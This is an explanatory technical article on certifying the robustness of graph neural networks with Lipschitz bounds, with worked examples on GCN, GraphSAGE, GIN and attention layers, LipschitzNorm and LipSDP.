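# Lipschitz and curvature bounds for certifying graph neural networks

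## What does it mean to certify a graph neural network with a Lipschitz bound?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges, such as scientific papers and their citations or the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Like other neural networks, GNNs sometimes change their predictions when the input changes only slightly, and a change in one part of a graph can flip the label of a node elsewhere. Certifying a prediction means proving that no change to the input up to a stated size will alter it, and this guarantee is called a certificate.

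One family of certificates uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the top class scores well above the others and the scores can change only slowly, the input must change a lot before the prediction does. A related tool, the curvature bound, limits how fast the output's rate of change can itself vary. Researchers developed both for networks with continuous inputs, such as images, and much of the difficulty lies in applying them to graphs.

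### Graphs and the GCN layer

Two matrices describe a graph of N nodes. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Row i of the feature matrix X holds the features of node i. In Cora, a standard test graph, the nodes are 2,708 papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each paper's row in X has 1,433 entries that record which words occur in the paper. The usual task on such a graph is node classification, which in Cora means predicting the topics of the remaining papers given the topics of a few. In graph classification, the network combines the vectors of all the nodes into one vector and predicts a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

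The most studied GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H holds the current vector of every node, one per row. In the first layer, H is X. The learned weight matrix W transforms each node's vector in the same way. Multiplying by Â then replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors. Finally, the activation σ acts on each entry separately. It is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers, with a softmax in place of the second ReLU. Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a certificate can be computed from the scores directly.

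To build the normalised adjacency matrix Â, we first add an edge from every node to itself (a self-loop), so that each node keeps part of its own vector. We then count each node's edges, including the self-loop, to get its degree, and divide the entry for nodes i and j by the square root of the product of their degrees. Kipf and Welling adopted this method because the matrix they first derived had eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so multiplying by it repeatedly could make the numbers explode or vanish.

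Take a path of three nodes, a–b–c. With self-loops the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, and Â is

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1/2 | 1/√6 | 0 |
| **b** | 1/√6 | 1/3 | 1/√6 |
| **c** | 0 | 1/√6 | 1/2 |

where 1/√6 is about 0.41. Suppose each node carries a single number, and raise the number at a by 1. One multiplication by Â raises a's value by 0.5 and b's by 0.41 and leaves c alone. After a second multiplication c has risen too, by 1/√6 × 1/√6 = 1/6, although it has no edge to a. In a network of k layers a change can travel k steps, and no further. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, exploited this when they built the first certificate for GCNs. To certify one node they cut the graph down to the part that can reach it.

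### What the attacker may change

Certification concerns the worst case and doesn't require a human adversary, even though the literature refers to attackers. For example, Günnemann notes in *Graph Neural Networks* that gene interaction networks often contain spurious edges because of how biologists construct them.

A certificate has to specify which part of the input may change. A feature perturbation changes only X, so the graph and Â stay the same. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) derives a Lipschitz constant for a GCN in this setting, and the proof relies on a node and its attacked copy having the same neighbourhood. A structure perturbation adds or deletes edges, which changes Â but leaves the features the same. A constant for one case does not carry over to the other, because the two constants measure changes to different inputs.

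The timing of the change also matters. In a test-time attack, called evasion, the attacker changes the input after the weights have been fixed. In a training-time attack, called poisoning, the network learns its weights from data the attacker has already altered. Günnemann reports a poisoning attack that changed 5% of the edges and cut accuracy by around 6 to 16 percentage points. Weights learned from the clean graph lost almost no accuracy on the attacked graph, so the harm came through training. The certificates that follow take the weights as given and therefore cover only test-time attacks. This is more of a restriction for graphs than for images. A GNN commonly trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it must classify. There is then no separate future data to tamper with, and Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural threat in that setting.

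The attacker also has a budget, which is the largest number or size of changes allowed. For binary features, Zügner and Günnemann combine a global budget Q on the number of changed entries in the whole neighbourhood with a local budget q on the number at any one node. With Q = 12 and q = 3, an attacker could alter three words in each of four papers, but not twelve words in one. "Local" and "global" also describe the attacker's aim. A local attack targets the prediction for one node, whereas a global attack uses a single altered graph to spoil as many predictions as possible. A certificate for one node protects it against local attacks. Certificates for many nodes also limit a global attack, since it can flip only the predictions for nodes without one. This limit tends to be pessimistic because the global attacker must use the same altered graph for every node.

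Lipschitz certificates usually measure the budget with the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, where the matrix δ is the change to X. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ, so it combines changes at different nodes. For example, a change of 0.3 in one feature of node a and 0.4 in one feature of node b has size √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A limit on ‖δ‖₂ is therefore a global budget, with no separate cap for each node.

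### What a failed attack leaves open

It is often easy to find a perturbation that changes a prediction. Günnemann describes results for Nettack, an attack that rewires the graph around a chosen target node. For a GCN trained on a version of Cora, Nettack could change the prediction for almost every node with a budget of half the target's degree. A large fraction of nodes remained vulnerable even when the attack could only modify nodes other than the target.

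An attack can prove that a graph neural network is vulnerable by finding a perturbation that changes its prediction, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, because the search is heuristic and may have missed one. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) tested seven popular defences that had withstood attacks in published evaluations, using new attacks designed around how the defences worked. All seven were less robust than reported, and a plain GCN without any defence did better than some of them. Researchers had found the same problem with defences for image models some years earlier.

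What one would like to know is the worst-case margin. For a node with predicted class y and a rival class j, it is the smallest lead that y can have over j anywhere within the budget:

m(y, j) = minimum over all allowed graphs G′ of [ f(G′)_y − f(G′)_j ],

where f(G′)_y is the score of class y on the altered graph. If m(y, j) is positive for every rival j, no allowed change can alter the prediction. If it is negative for some rival, one can.

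This minimum is usually infeasible to compute. There are about 50 trillion ways to switch just five of the 1,433 word entries of a single Cora paper, and because the network is not a convex function of its input, a search may get stuck far from the minimum. Certification methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, so is the worst-case margin, and the node is certified. If the bound is negative, the node may or may not be robust. For example, if the true worst-case margin is 0.3 and the method returns −0.2, the node is robust but is not certified. A failed attack does not prove robustness either, so some nodes are neither successfully attacked nor certified, and a good certificate leaves few of them.

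Some methods get a lower bound by solving a relaxed version of the minimisation, and randomised smoothing gets one by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the graph. A Lipschitz bound is about the simplest method. It takes the margin on the clean graph and subtracts the most that the margin could have lost.

Whatever the method, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point and also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A network can be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates are tiny if its margins are tiny.

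### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. The formula contains one norm for outputs and one for inputs, which can differ. The constant depends on both, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes them in its symbol. For example, the Lipschitz constant of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ is √2 if input changes are measured by the Euclidean norm, 2 if they are measured by the maximum norm (the largest single change), and 1 if they are measured by the sum of the absolute changes. A statement that a network "has Lipschitz constant 2" is therefore incomplete without the norms. Below, both norms are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

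For a differentiable function with a single output, the Lipschitz constant is the maximum length of its gradient over the domain. Finding it is hard because it requires maximising over all inputs. Maximising over only a region, typically a ball around the input to be certified, gives a local constant, which is never larger than the global one. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue that the global constant is a poor guide even for an ideal classifier. Such a classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change steeply at the borders between classes, so its global constant would reflect the borders even though most inputs lie in the flat regions. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

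The Lipschitz constant always applies to the network's class scores. A classifier that predicts more than one label cannot be Lipschitz, because its output jumps from one class to another at the decision boundary.

### From the constant to a certified radius

Let F(X) be the vector of class scores at the node in question, y the predicted class, and M the margin, that is, the score of y minus the score of the strongest rival. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L. Somebody now adds δ to the features. Call the resulting change in the scores Δ = F(X + δ) − F(X). By the definition of L,

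‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

The lead of y over a rival j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. How much of the lead can disappear, given the total length of Δ? The worst case puts all the movement into these two scores and splits it equally, with y falling by ‖Δ‖₂/√2 and j rising by the same amount. The lead then shrinks by twice that, which is √2·‖Δ‖₂. No other split does more damage (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

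|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2·‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖₂.

The lead over any rival was at least M to begin with. After the change it is at least M − √2·L·‖δ‖₂, whichever rival one picks, and so the margin as a function of the input has a constant of at most √2·L. The lead stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, for every change with

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form for image classifiers, but the argument doesn't depend on the input being an image. It also applies to a GNN with a fixed graph, where X is again a list of numbers. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the scores of all nodes taken together, it is also one for the scores of each node. One value of L and one run of the network therefore give every node its own radius, proportional to its margin.

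Other norms change only the factor in front. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version, in which √2 becomes 2 for the maximum norm. Under that norm, one score can fall by the full L times the size of the change while the other rises by the same amount.

One can often avoid the factor of √2 by bounding the Lipschitz constant K of the margin itself, which gives a certified radius of M/K. As a running example, suppose a node has a margin of 1 and its margin has Lipschitz constant 2. The certified radius is 1/2 = 0.5, and under changes of size at most 0.3 the margin stays at least 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If we knew only that the *scores* have constant 2, the margin's constant could be as large as 2√2, and the radius would drop to about 0.35. Bounding the margin directly can give a larger radius because √2·L allows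 for two scores changing in exactly opposite directions at the maximum rate, which a particular network may never do. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a variant that uses the distance between the last layer's weights for the two classes. For a linear classifier, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the direct bound gives the exact distance to the nearest input where the prediction changes.

The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, so neither a large margin nor a small constant is very informative alone. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the margins and the constant ten times larger, which leaves every radius unchanged.

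A local Lipschitz constant can replace the global one, but it holds only inside its region, so the certificate cannot extend beyond that region. If the region is a ball of radius R around the input and K_R is the margin's Lipschitz constant there, the certified radius is the smaller of M/K_R and R. For the earlier node with margin M = 1, if the constant is 1 within distance 0.6, M/K_R is 1 but the certified radius is only 0.6. If widening the ball to radius 0.8 raises the constant to 1.25, M/K_R and the certified radius are both 0.8. If the constant reaches 2 in a ball of radius 1, the certified radius drops back to 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the largest certified radius over all R.

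### When the constant is only an upper bound

Computing the true Lipschitz constant is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so one computes an upper bound instead. The certificate remains sound because overestimating the constant only shrinks the certified radius. If the true constant of the margin is 2 and the computed bound is 4, the formula gives a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and every perturbation within 0.25 is still safe. An underestimate can make the certificate unsound. For example, taking the steepest gradient found among many sampled inputs may give a number below the true constant. With an estimate of 1, the formula would give a radius of 1, but a change of size 0.6 might already flip the prediction.

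So one overestimates the constant, which can make the certified radius much smaller. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this effect on a small image classifier with ordinary training. The radius from their computed bound was about 40 times smaller than the true global constant would have allowed, and using the true local constant instead would have gained only another 13%. These figures are approximate because they had to estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. If a bound overestimated a true constant of 2 by a factor of 40, the constant used would be 80, and a node with margin 1 would have a certified radius of 0.0125.

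Whether such a radius is useful depends on the smallest possible change to the input. For an image, a radius of 0.012 still covered a change of one brightness level in several pixels. But when features are binary, as Zügner and Günnemann point out, a radius below 1 does not cover a change to even one entry. Even the radius of 0.5 that the exact constant would have given is therefore too small.

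## How is the bound computed when only node features change?

If an attacker can change only the node features, Â stays fixed, and each layer of a GCN multiplies its input by two known matrices. The Lipschitz constant is then easy to bound by calculating the most each layer can magnify a change and multiplying these factors together. The same method works for GNNs that average or add up the neighbours' vectors. Attention is harder because the features also determine how much weight each neighbour gets.

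### The product bound for a GCN

Suppose two inputs to a layer differ by a matrix D, with one row per node. Before the activation, the outputs differ by ÂDW. Multiplying by Â acts on each column of D separately and stretches it by at most ‖Â‖₂, the spectral norm of Â. (The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measured in Euclidean length.) Multiplying by W does the same to each row, so

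‖ÂDW‖ ≤ ‖Â‖₂ · ‖W‖₂ · ‖D‖,

where ‖D‖ is the Euclidean norm of D's entries. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the constant of the whole layer is at most ‖Â‖₂ · ‖W‖₂. The next layer can magnify the difference again by its own factor. For a GCN with k layers and weight matrices W₁, …, W_k, this gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖Â‖₂^k · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_k‖₂.

Other activations may add a factor. Luo and colleagues list a constant of 1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Ten layers of GELU would therefore multiply the bound by about 3.4.

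This formula depends on the graph only through ‖Â‖₂, which is 1 for every graph. Because Â is symmetric, its spectral norm is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, so it is enough to show that 1 is an eigenvalue and that no eigenvalue has an absolute value greater than 1.

Let d_i be the degree of node i, including its self-loop, and give each node the value √d_i. The entry of Â for neighbours i and j is 1/√(d_i d_j), so neighbour j contributes √d_j/√(d_i d_j) = 1/√d_i to node i. The d_i contributions add up to √d_i, so multiplying by Â leaves the values unchanged, and 1 is an eigenvalue. On the path a–b–c from earlier, the values are √2, √3 and √2, and node a gets 1/2 × √2 + 1/√6 × √3 = √2.

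To see that no eigenvalue is larger, take any values x_i and note that

2|x_i x_j| / √(d_i d_j) ≤ x_i²/d_i + x_j²/d_j,

since the right side minus the left is a square. Now add this up over all ordered pairs of neighbours, self-loops included. The left side comes to at least 2|xᵀÂx|. On the right, each x_i²/d_i appears 2d_i times, which makes 2‖x‖². Hence |xᵀÂx| ≤ ‖x‖². If x is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then xᵀÂx = λ‖x‖², so |λ| ≤ 1.

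So for a GCN, the product bound is the product of the weights' spectral norms, however large or dense the graph is. For example, if a two-layer GCN has weight matrices with spectral norms 2 and 1.5, the Lipschitz constant of its scores is at most 3, and a node with margin 1 has a certified radius of 1/(√2 × 3), or about 0.24. With the matrix that Kipf and Welling first derived, whose eigenvalues go up to 2, the bound for k layers could have been 2^k times larger, or 1,024 times larger for ten layers.

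### Computing the weight norms

Computing a spectral norm exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix's size. The usual shortcut is power iteration. In the version Luo and colleagues describe, it starts with a random vector u of length 1. Each round multiplies u by Wᵀ and rescales the result to length 1 to get v, then multiplies v by W. The length of Wv is the current estimate of ‖W‖₂, and Wv rescaled to length 1 becomes the new u. Each round turns the vectors further towards the direction that W stretches most. After T rounds, the error has shrunk at least as fast as (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest and second-largest singular values of W, so convergence can be slow when the two are close.

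A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has spectral norm 2. With the starting vector u = (0.6, 0.8), the first three estimates of this norm are 1.75, 1.98 and 1.999.

These estimates approach 2 from below, as they always do, because Wv can't be longer than ‖W‖₂ when v has length 1. A slight underestimate does little harm in training, but it can make a certificate unsound. An exact decomposition after training avoids this problem and takes little compute for the weight matrices of most GNNs. The Euclidean norm of W's entries is also safe because it is never below the spectral norm, but it can be much larger. For the 16 × 16 identity matrix, it is 4, while the spectral norm is 1.

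### Averaging or adding the neighbours

Other GNNs replace Â with a different matrix, and the same derivation applies with that matrix's norm in place of ‖Â‖₂. In *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks*, Jia, Zou and colleagues (2023) derived such bounds for GCN, GraphSAGE and attention networks and used them to regularise training.

One common version of GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' vectors. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi, 2021) describes this mean aggregation, alongside the symmetric normalisation, as dividing each row of the adjacency matrix by the node's degree, so that every row sums to 1. A GraphSAGE layer usually has one weight matrix, W_self, for the node's own vector and another, W_neigh, for the average. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants,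 so the layer's constant is at most ‖W_self‖₂ + ‖M‖₂ · ‖W_neigh‖₂, where M is the averaging matrix. On large graphs, GraphSAGE often averages only a random sample of the neighbours. Each sample gives a different M, so a certificate computed from one sample need not hold for the next.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours' vectors without scaling them. Each layer computes

H′ = MLP((1 + ε)H + AH),

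where ε sets the weight of the node's own vector and MLP is a small ordinary network that processes each node separately. Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, bound the MLP by the product of its spectral norms and the aggregation step by |1 + ε| + d_max, where d_max is the largest degree in the graph. The second bound holds because the spectral norm of A is at most d_max. They report a largest degree of 168 for Cora. With ε = 0, each layer then contributes a factor of 169, and two layers contribute 28,561 before the weights come in. For the small molecules of the MUTAG dataset, where the largest degree is 3, two layers contribute only 16.

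Using the spectral norm of A itself gives a smaller bound. *GraphVec* (2026), which turns whole graphs into vectors, does this for GIN. It raises the spectral norm to the power of the network's depth and takes the largest value over all graphs in the dataset, so that one constant covers them all.

### A star with 100 leaves

In this example, a central node is connected to 100 leaves, which have no other edges. The graph has no self-loops, and each node has a single numerical feature.

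If the centre rises by 1, sum aggregation raises each of the 100 leaves by 1, so the change at the leaves has Euclidean length √100 = 10. Mean aggregation gives the same result because the centre is each leaf's only neighbour. Symmetric normalisation gives every edge a weight of 1/√(100 × 1) = 1/10, so each leaf rises by 0.1 and the total change has length 1.

In the maximum norm, the worst change raises every leaf by 1. The centre then rises by 100 under the sum, by 1 under the mean and by 100 × 1/10 = 10 under symmetric normalisation. The table gives the constants for these two norms and for the sum of absolute changes.

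| Aggregation | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Symmetric normalisation | 1 | 10 | 10 |

So symmetric normalisation has the smallest constant in the Euclidean norm, and the mean has the smallest in the maximum norm. The mean's constant in the maximum norm is 1 on every graph, because an average cannot change by more than the largest change among the numbers averaged. Its Euclidean constant depends on how unequal the degrees are and is at most √(d_max/d_min), a limit the star reaches. Adding self-loops would lower the star's constant to about 5, because each leaf would then average the centre's value with its own.

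The star also shows how much looser the GIN bound becomes when it uses the largest degree. With ε = 0, |1 + ε| + d_max is 101, while the true norm of the aggregation step is 1 + 10 = 11. Over two layers, the bound using the largest degree is 84 times larger than the one using the true norm. Cora has a node with 168 neighbours, so the spectral norm of A is at least √168, about 13, and using the true norm could tighten the bound by a similar factor.

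A smaller constant in one norm does not by itself mean a better certificate, because radii in different norms measure different things. A radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm covers a change of up to 0.1 at each of the star's 101 nodes at once. The largest such change has Euclidean length √101 × 0.1, or about 1. The maximum norm suits measurement noise that affects every entry a little, while the Euclidean norm suits an attacker whose total change is limited.

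*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) derives GCN bounds for feature attacks in the maximum norm and in the sum of absolute changes. Both bounds contain sums of normalised walks. Each sum covers every walk of a given number of steps from a node, multiplying the entries of the normalised adjacency matrix along each walk and adding up the products. Because these entries are never negative, one can track the largest possible change at each node through all the layers, which can give a tighter bound than taking the worst case afresh at every layer. On the star, multiplying layer by layer gives a factor of 10 × 10 = 100 for two layers in the maximum norm. The true factor is 1, because the centre has 100 two-step walks, each out to a leaf and back with weight 1/10 × 1/10, and these weights add up to 1, as do those of the two-step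 walks from any leaf.

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks are harder on sparser graphs because a change can spread along fewer walks, but their bound does not always support this. If all nodes have the same degree, every row of the normalised matrix sums to 1, so a ring and a complete graph get the same factor. Unequal degrees raise the walk sums. The paper's bound for GIN is also not a Lipschitz bound, because one of its terms depends on the size of the features and remains even when the attacker's budget is zero.

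### Why attention has no finite constant

In a graph attention network (GAT), a node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. The network computes the weights from these vectors by giving each neighbour a score and applying softmax to the scores. A feature change still changes the vectors being averaged, but it now also changes the weights.

The second effect can be arbitrarily large. Consider dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers, where the score is the product of a "query" from the node and a "key" from the neighbour. Let node a have the feature t and two neighbours with the features r and −r, and suppose that a attends only to these two. If queries, keys and values all equal the features, the scores are tr and −tr, and the output at a is

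r · tanh(tr).

At t = 0, both neighbours get equal weight, and the output is 0 with slope r². With r = 10, raising t by 0.01 moves the output by about 1, a hundred times the change in t. With r = 100, raising t by only 0.0001 also moves the output by about 1, which is 10,000 times the change in t. Since r can be as large as we like, no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved the general result for dot-product self-attention in 2021.

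Confining the features to a bounded region makes the Lipschitz constant finite again. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because real inputs are bounded anyway. Word features are also bounded, but the constant still depends on the size of the region. *SAG-Sep* (2026), which applies attention to sparse graphs, obtains a bound that grows with the square of the feature size, as the slope does in the example.

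The original GAT uses scores that are close to linear in the features, and it has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose two neighbours have feature vectors (s, r) and (0, −r), and the score is the first coordinate. The second coordinate of the output is then r · tanh(s/2). Its slope at s = 0 is r/2, which grows without limit as r increases.

### LipschitzNorm

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, solved this by rescaling the scores. For linear scores QᵀX, where the columns of X are the input vectors and Q holds learned weights, their method, LipschitzNorm, divides every score by

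‖Q‖_F · max_j ‖x_j‖₂.

The first factor is the Euclidean norm of Q's entries, and the second is the length of the longest input vector. In a GNN, this maximum length is taken over the neighbours of one node, so each neighbourhood has its own divisor.

In the last example, the divisor is about r when r is much larger than s. The score becomes s/r, and the output becomes roughly r · tanh(s/(2r)), whose slope at s = 0 is 1/2 for every r. Larger features still make the output more sensitive to the weights, but they now make the weights less sensitive to the features by the same factor.

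The division also keeps all scores between −1 and 1, which limits how unequal the weights can be. With m outputs and n inputs, Dasoulas and colleagues prove that the attention step has a constant of at most

e · √(m/n) + √8.

For m = n this is about 5.5, and for one node with four neighbours it is about 4.2. The first term bounds the effect of changing the vectors, and the second bounds the effect of changing the weights. For dot-product attention, the divisor is the largest of the three pairwise products of ‖Q‖_F, the length of the longest key and the length of the longest value, where Q now holds the queries. The bound becomes e^√3 · √(m/n) + 2√6, or about 10.6 for m = n. With this division, attention can no longer be very selective, because no neighbour can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another.

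LipschitzNorm was meant to help train deeper networks, where gradients can explode because large layer constants multiply. In a 20-layer GAT on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights reached the order of 10⁸ within 100 epochs, but they stayed stable with LipschitzNorm. The table below gives test accuracy in percent on Cora and on PubMed, a larger citation graph. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output.

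| Network | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 38.2 | 29.5 | 68.9 | 28.2 |
| GAT with residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| GAT with LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| GAT with both | 80.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

LipschitzNorm improved the deep networks, but they did no better than shallow ones on these tasks. A plain two-layer GAT reached 82.3% on Cora, more than any network in the table. Depth helped when the task required information from distant nodes, which Dasoulas and colleagues tested by deleting the features of all unlabelled nodes. On Cora, the best plain GAT then scored 65.3% with 4 layers, while a GAT with LipschitzNorm scored 75.3% with 11. On PubMed the figures were 63.1% with 4 layers and 73.3% with 15. PairNorm, another normalisation, came close on Cora with 73.8% and was slightly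 ahead on CiteSeer, a third citation graph, with 51.7% against 50.9%. On Cora, PubMed and two larger graphs, attention models with more than 15 layers failed to converge without normalisation but still learned with LipschitzNorm.

None of these experiments attacked or certified the networks, and the bound would have been of little use for certifying the deep ones. Thirty layers with a constant of 5.5 each give a product of about 10²², even if all the other weight matrices have spectral norm 1. A whole graph layer can also have a larger constant than a single neighbourhood, since one changed node may belong to many neighbourhoods. The extra factor is at most the square root of the largest neighbourhood size, and on Cora this square root is 13.

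Later work has mostly restricted the inputs rather than changing the scores. Luo and colleagues report a 2024 bound by Castin and colleagues for inputs in a ball of radius r. With 100 inputs and all weight factors equal to 1, the bound is about 39 for r = 1 and about 3,470 for r = 10. A 2025 refinement by Yudin and colleagues accounts for how sensitive the softmax is at the actual scores, which helps when one input has nearly all the weight. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) divides the dot products by the dimension of the vectors instead of the usual square root of the dimension. It proves that the attention step then has Lipschitz constant 1 if queries, keys and values have norm at most 1.

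For GAT itself, the 2026 analysis by Gany and colleagues includes a factor for how much one layer can magnify a change in its input vectors. This factor grows with the size of the features and the square root of the number of nodes. If every feature vector on Cora has length at most 1 and all the weight norms are 1, the factor is about 491 per layer, or 241,000 for two layers. A node with margin 1 would then have a certified radius of about 0.000003.

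## Why is the computed bound larger than the true constant, and how can it be tightened?

The product bound assumes that every layer magnifies the change it receives as much as it can. In practice, the change that one layer magnifies most rarely comes out in the direction that the next layer magnifies most.

Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, whose weight matrices are

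W₁ = diag(2, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 2),

where diag lists the entries on the diagonal and all other entries are 0. Both matrices have spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W₁ doubles the first coordinate and W₂ then divides it by ten, and for the second coordinate the two steps come in the opposite order. Each coordinate therefore changes by a factor of 0.2 overall, and a ReLU between the layers cannot raise this. The true constant is 0.2, one twentieth of the bound. A node with margin 1 would get a certified radius of 0.18 from the bound and 3.5 from the true constant.

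Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how large this effect could be in a deep network. They assumed that each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. A ReLU passes or blocks each hidden unit, so the worst pattern passes only the units where the dominant directions of the matrices before and after it agree in sign. In wide layers, the overlap between these directions is then about 1/π, so each activation layer makes the product bound about π times too large. For five linear layers with four activation layers between them, the factor is π⁴, or about 97. Scaman and Virmaux treat this as the most one could hope to gain, because trained layers are not independent of one another and stretch more than one direction.

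In a GCN, the graph adds nothing to this mismatch as long as the bound covers all nodes together. Every layer multiplies by the same Â, whose worst-case input is the vector with entries √d_i. Â leaves this vector unchanged, so it is also the worst case for Â in the next layer. The norm of Â^k is therefore exactly 1, and the slack must come from the weights and activations.

### The exact constant is out of reach

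At a given input, each ReLU is on or off, and the whole network acts as a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices that occur. With n hidden units there can be up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, so checking them one by one becomes impractical as n grows.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the gradient is a sum of vectors, one for each unit that is on, so finding the true Lipschitz constant means finding the set of units with the longest sum. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their result also covers GCNs, because on a graph with a single node Â is 1 and a GCN is an ordinary network.

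The Lipschitz constant is also hard to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a result by Froese and colleagues implies that approximation within any fixed factor is NP-hard even for three-layer networks. So if P ≠ NP, no sound polynomial-time method can keep its overestimate within a fixed factor on all networks, though its bounds may still be close to the true constant on the networks people use.

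### LipSDP

The product bound uses only one fact about ReLU, namely that it never increases the length of a change. More is true of each unit separately. If a unit's input changes by Δa, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δa, so

Δz(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method on inequalities of this kind, called LipSDP. For one hidden layer, one looks for a number γ and a non-negative weight λ_i for each hidden unit such that

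γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i Δz_i(Δa_i − Δz_i)

for all possible values of Δx and Δz, where Δx is the change in the input and Δy the change in the output. Since the right side is never negative for a real change, ‖Δy‖ is at most √γ·‖Δx‖, and √γ is a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant. The inequality holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix, built from the weights, γ and the λ_i, has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest γ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle if the matrix is not too large.

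For the diagonal example, choose γ = 0.04, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 4. The left side of the inequality minus the right side is then

(0.2Δx₁ − 0.1Δz₁)² + (0.2Δx₂ − 2Δz₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives √0.04 = 0.2, the true constant.

LipSDP is hard to scale to GNNs because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, and a GNN has a separate copy of each hidden unit at every node. For the 2,708 papers in Cora, one hidden layer with 16 units per node gives 43,328 rows, so the matrix has about 1.9 billion entries even without the inputs. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones without loosening the bound. Their gain over LipSDP grows with depth, but GNNs usually have few layers and many nodes. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz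 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP and its faster variants as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

For a plain GCN, one can bound the global constant with a computation that does not grow with the number of nodes. If each hidden unit has the same λ at every node, and the node values are written in terms of the eigenvectors of Â, the LipSDP condition splits into one small condition per eigenvalue. Since no eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1, all of these hold if the condition for eigenvalue 1 holds, which is the condition for an ordinary network with the same weights. Running LipSDP on the weight matrices alone therefore gives a bound that is valid for the GCN on every graph. With the diagonal weights above, the GCN's constant is at most 0.2 for any number of nodes. This method requires Â to be symmetric and all nodes to be treated alike, so it does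 not extend to bounds that depend on the input.

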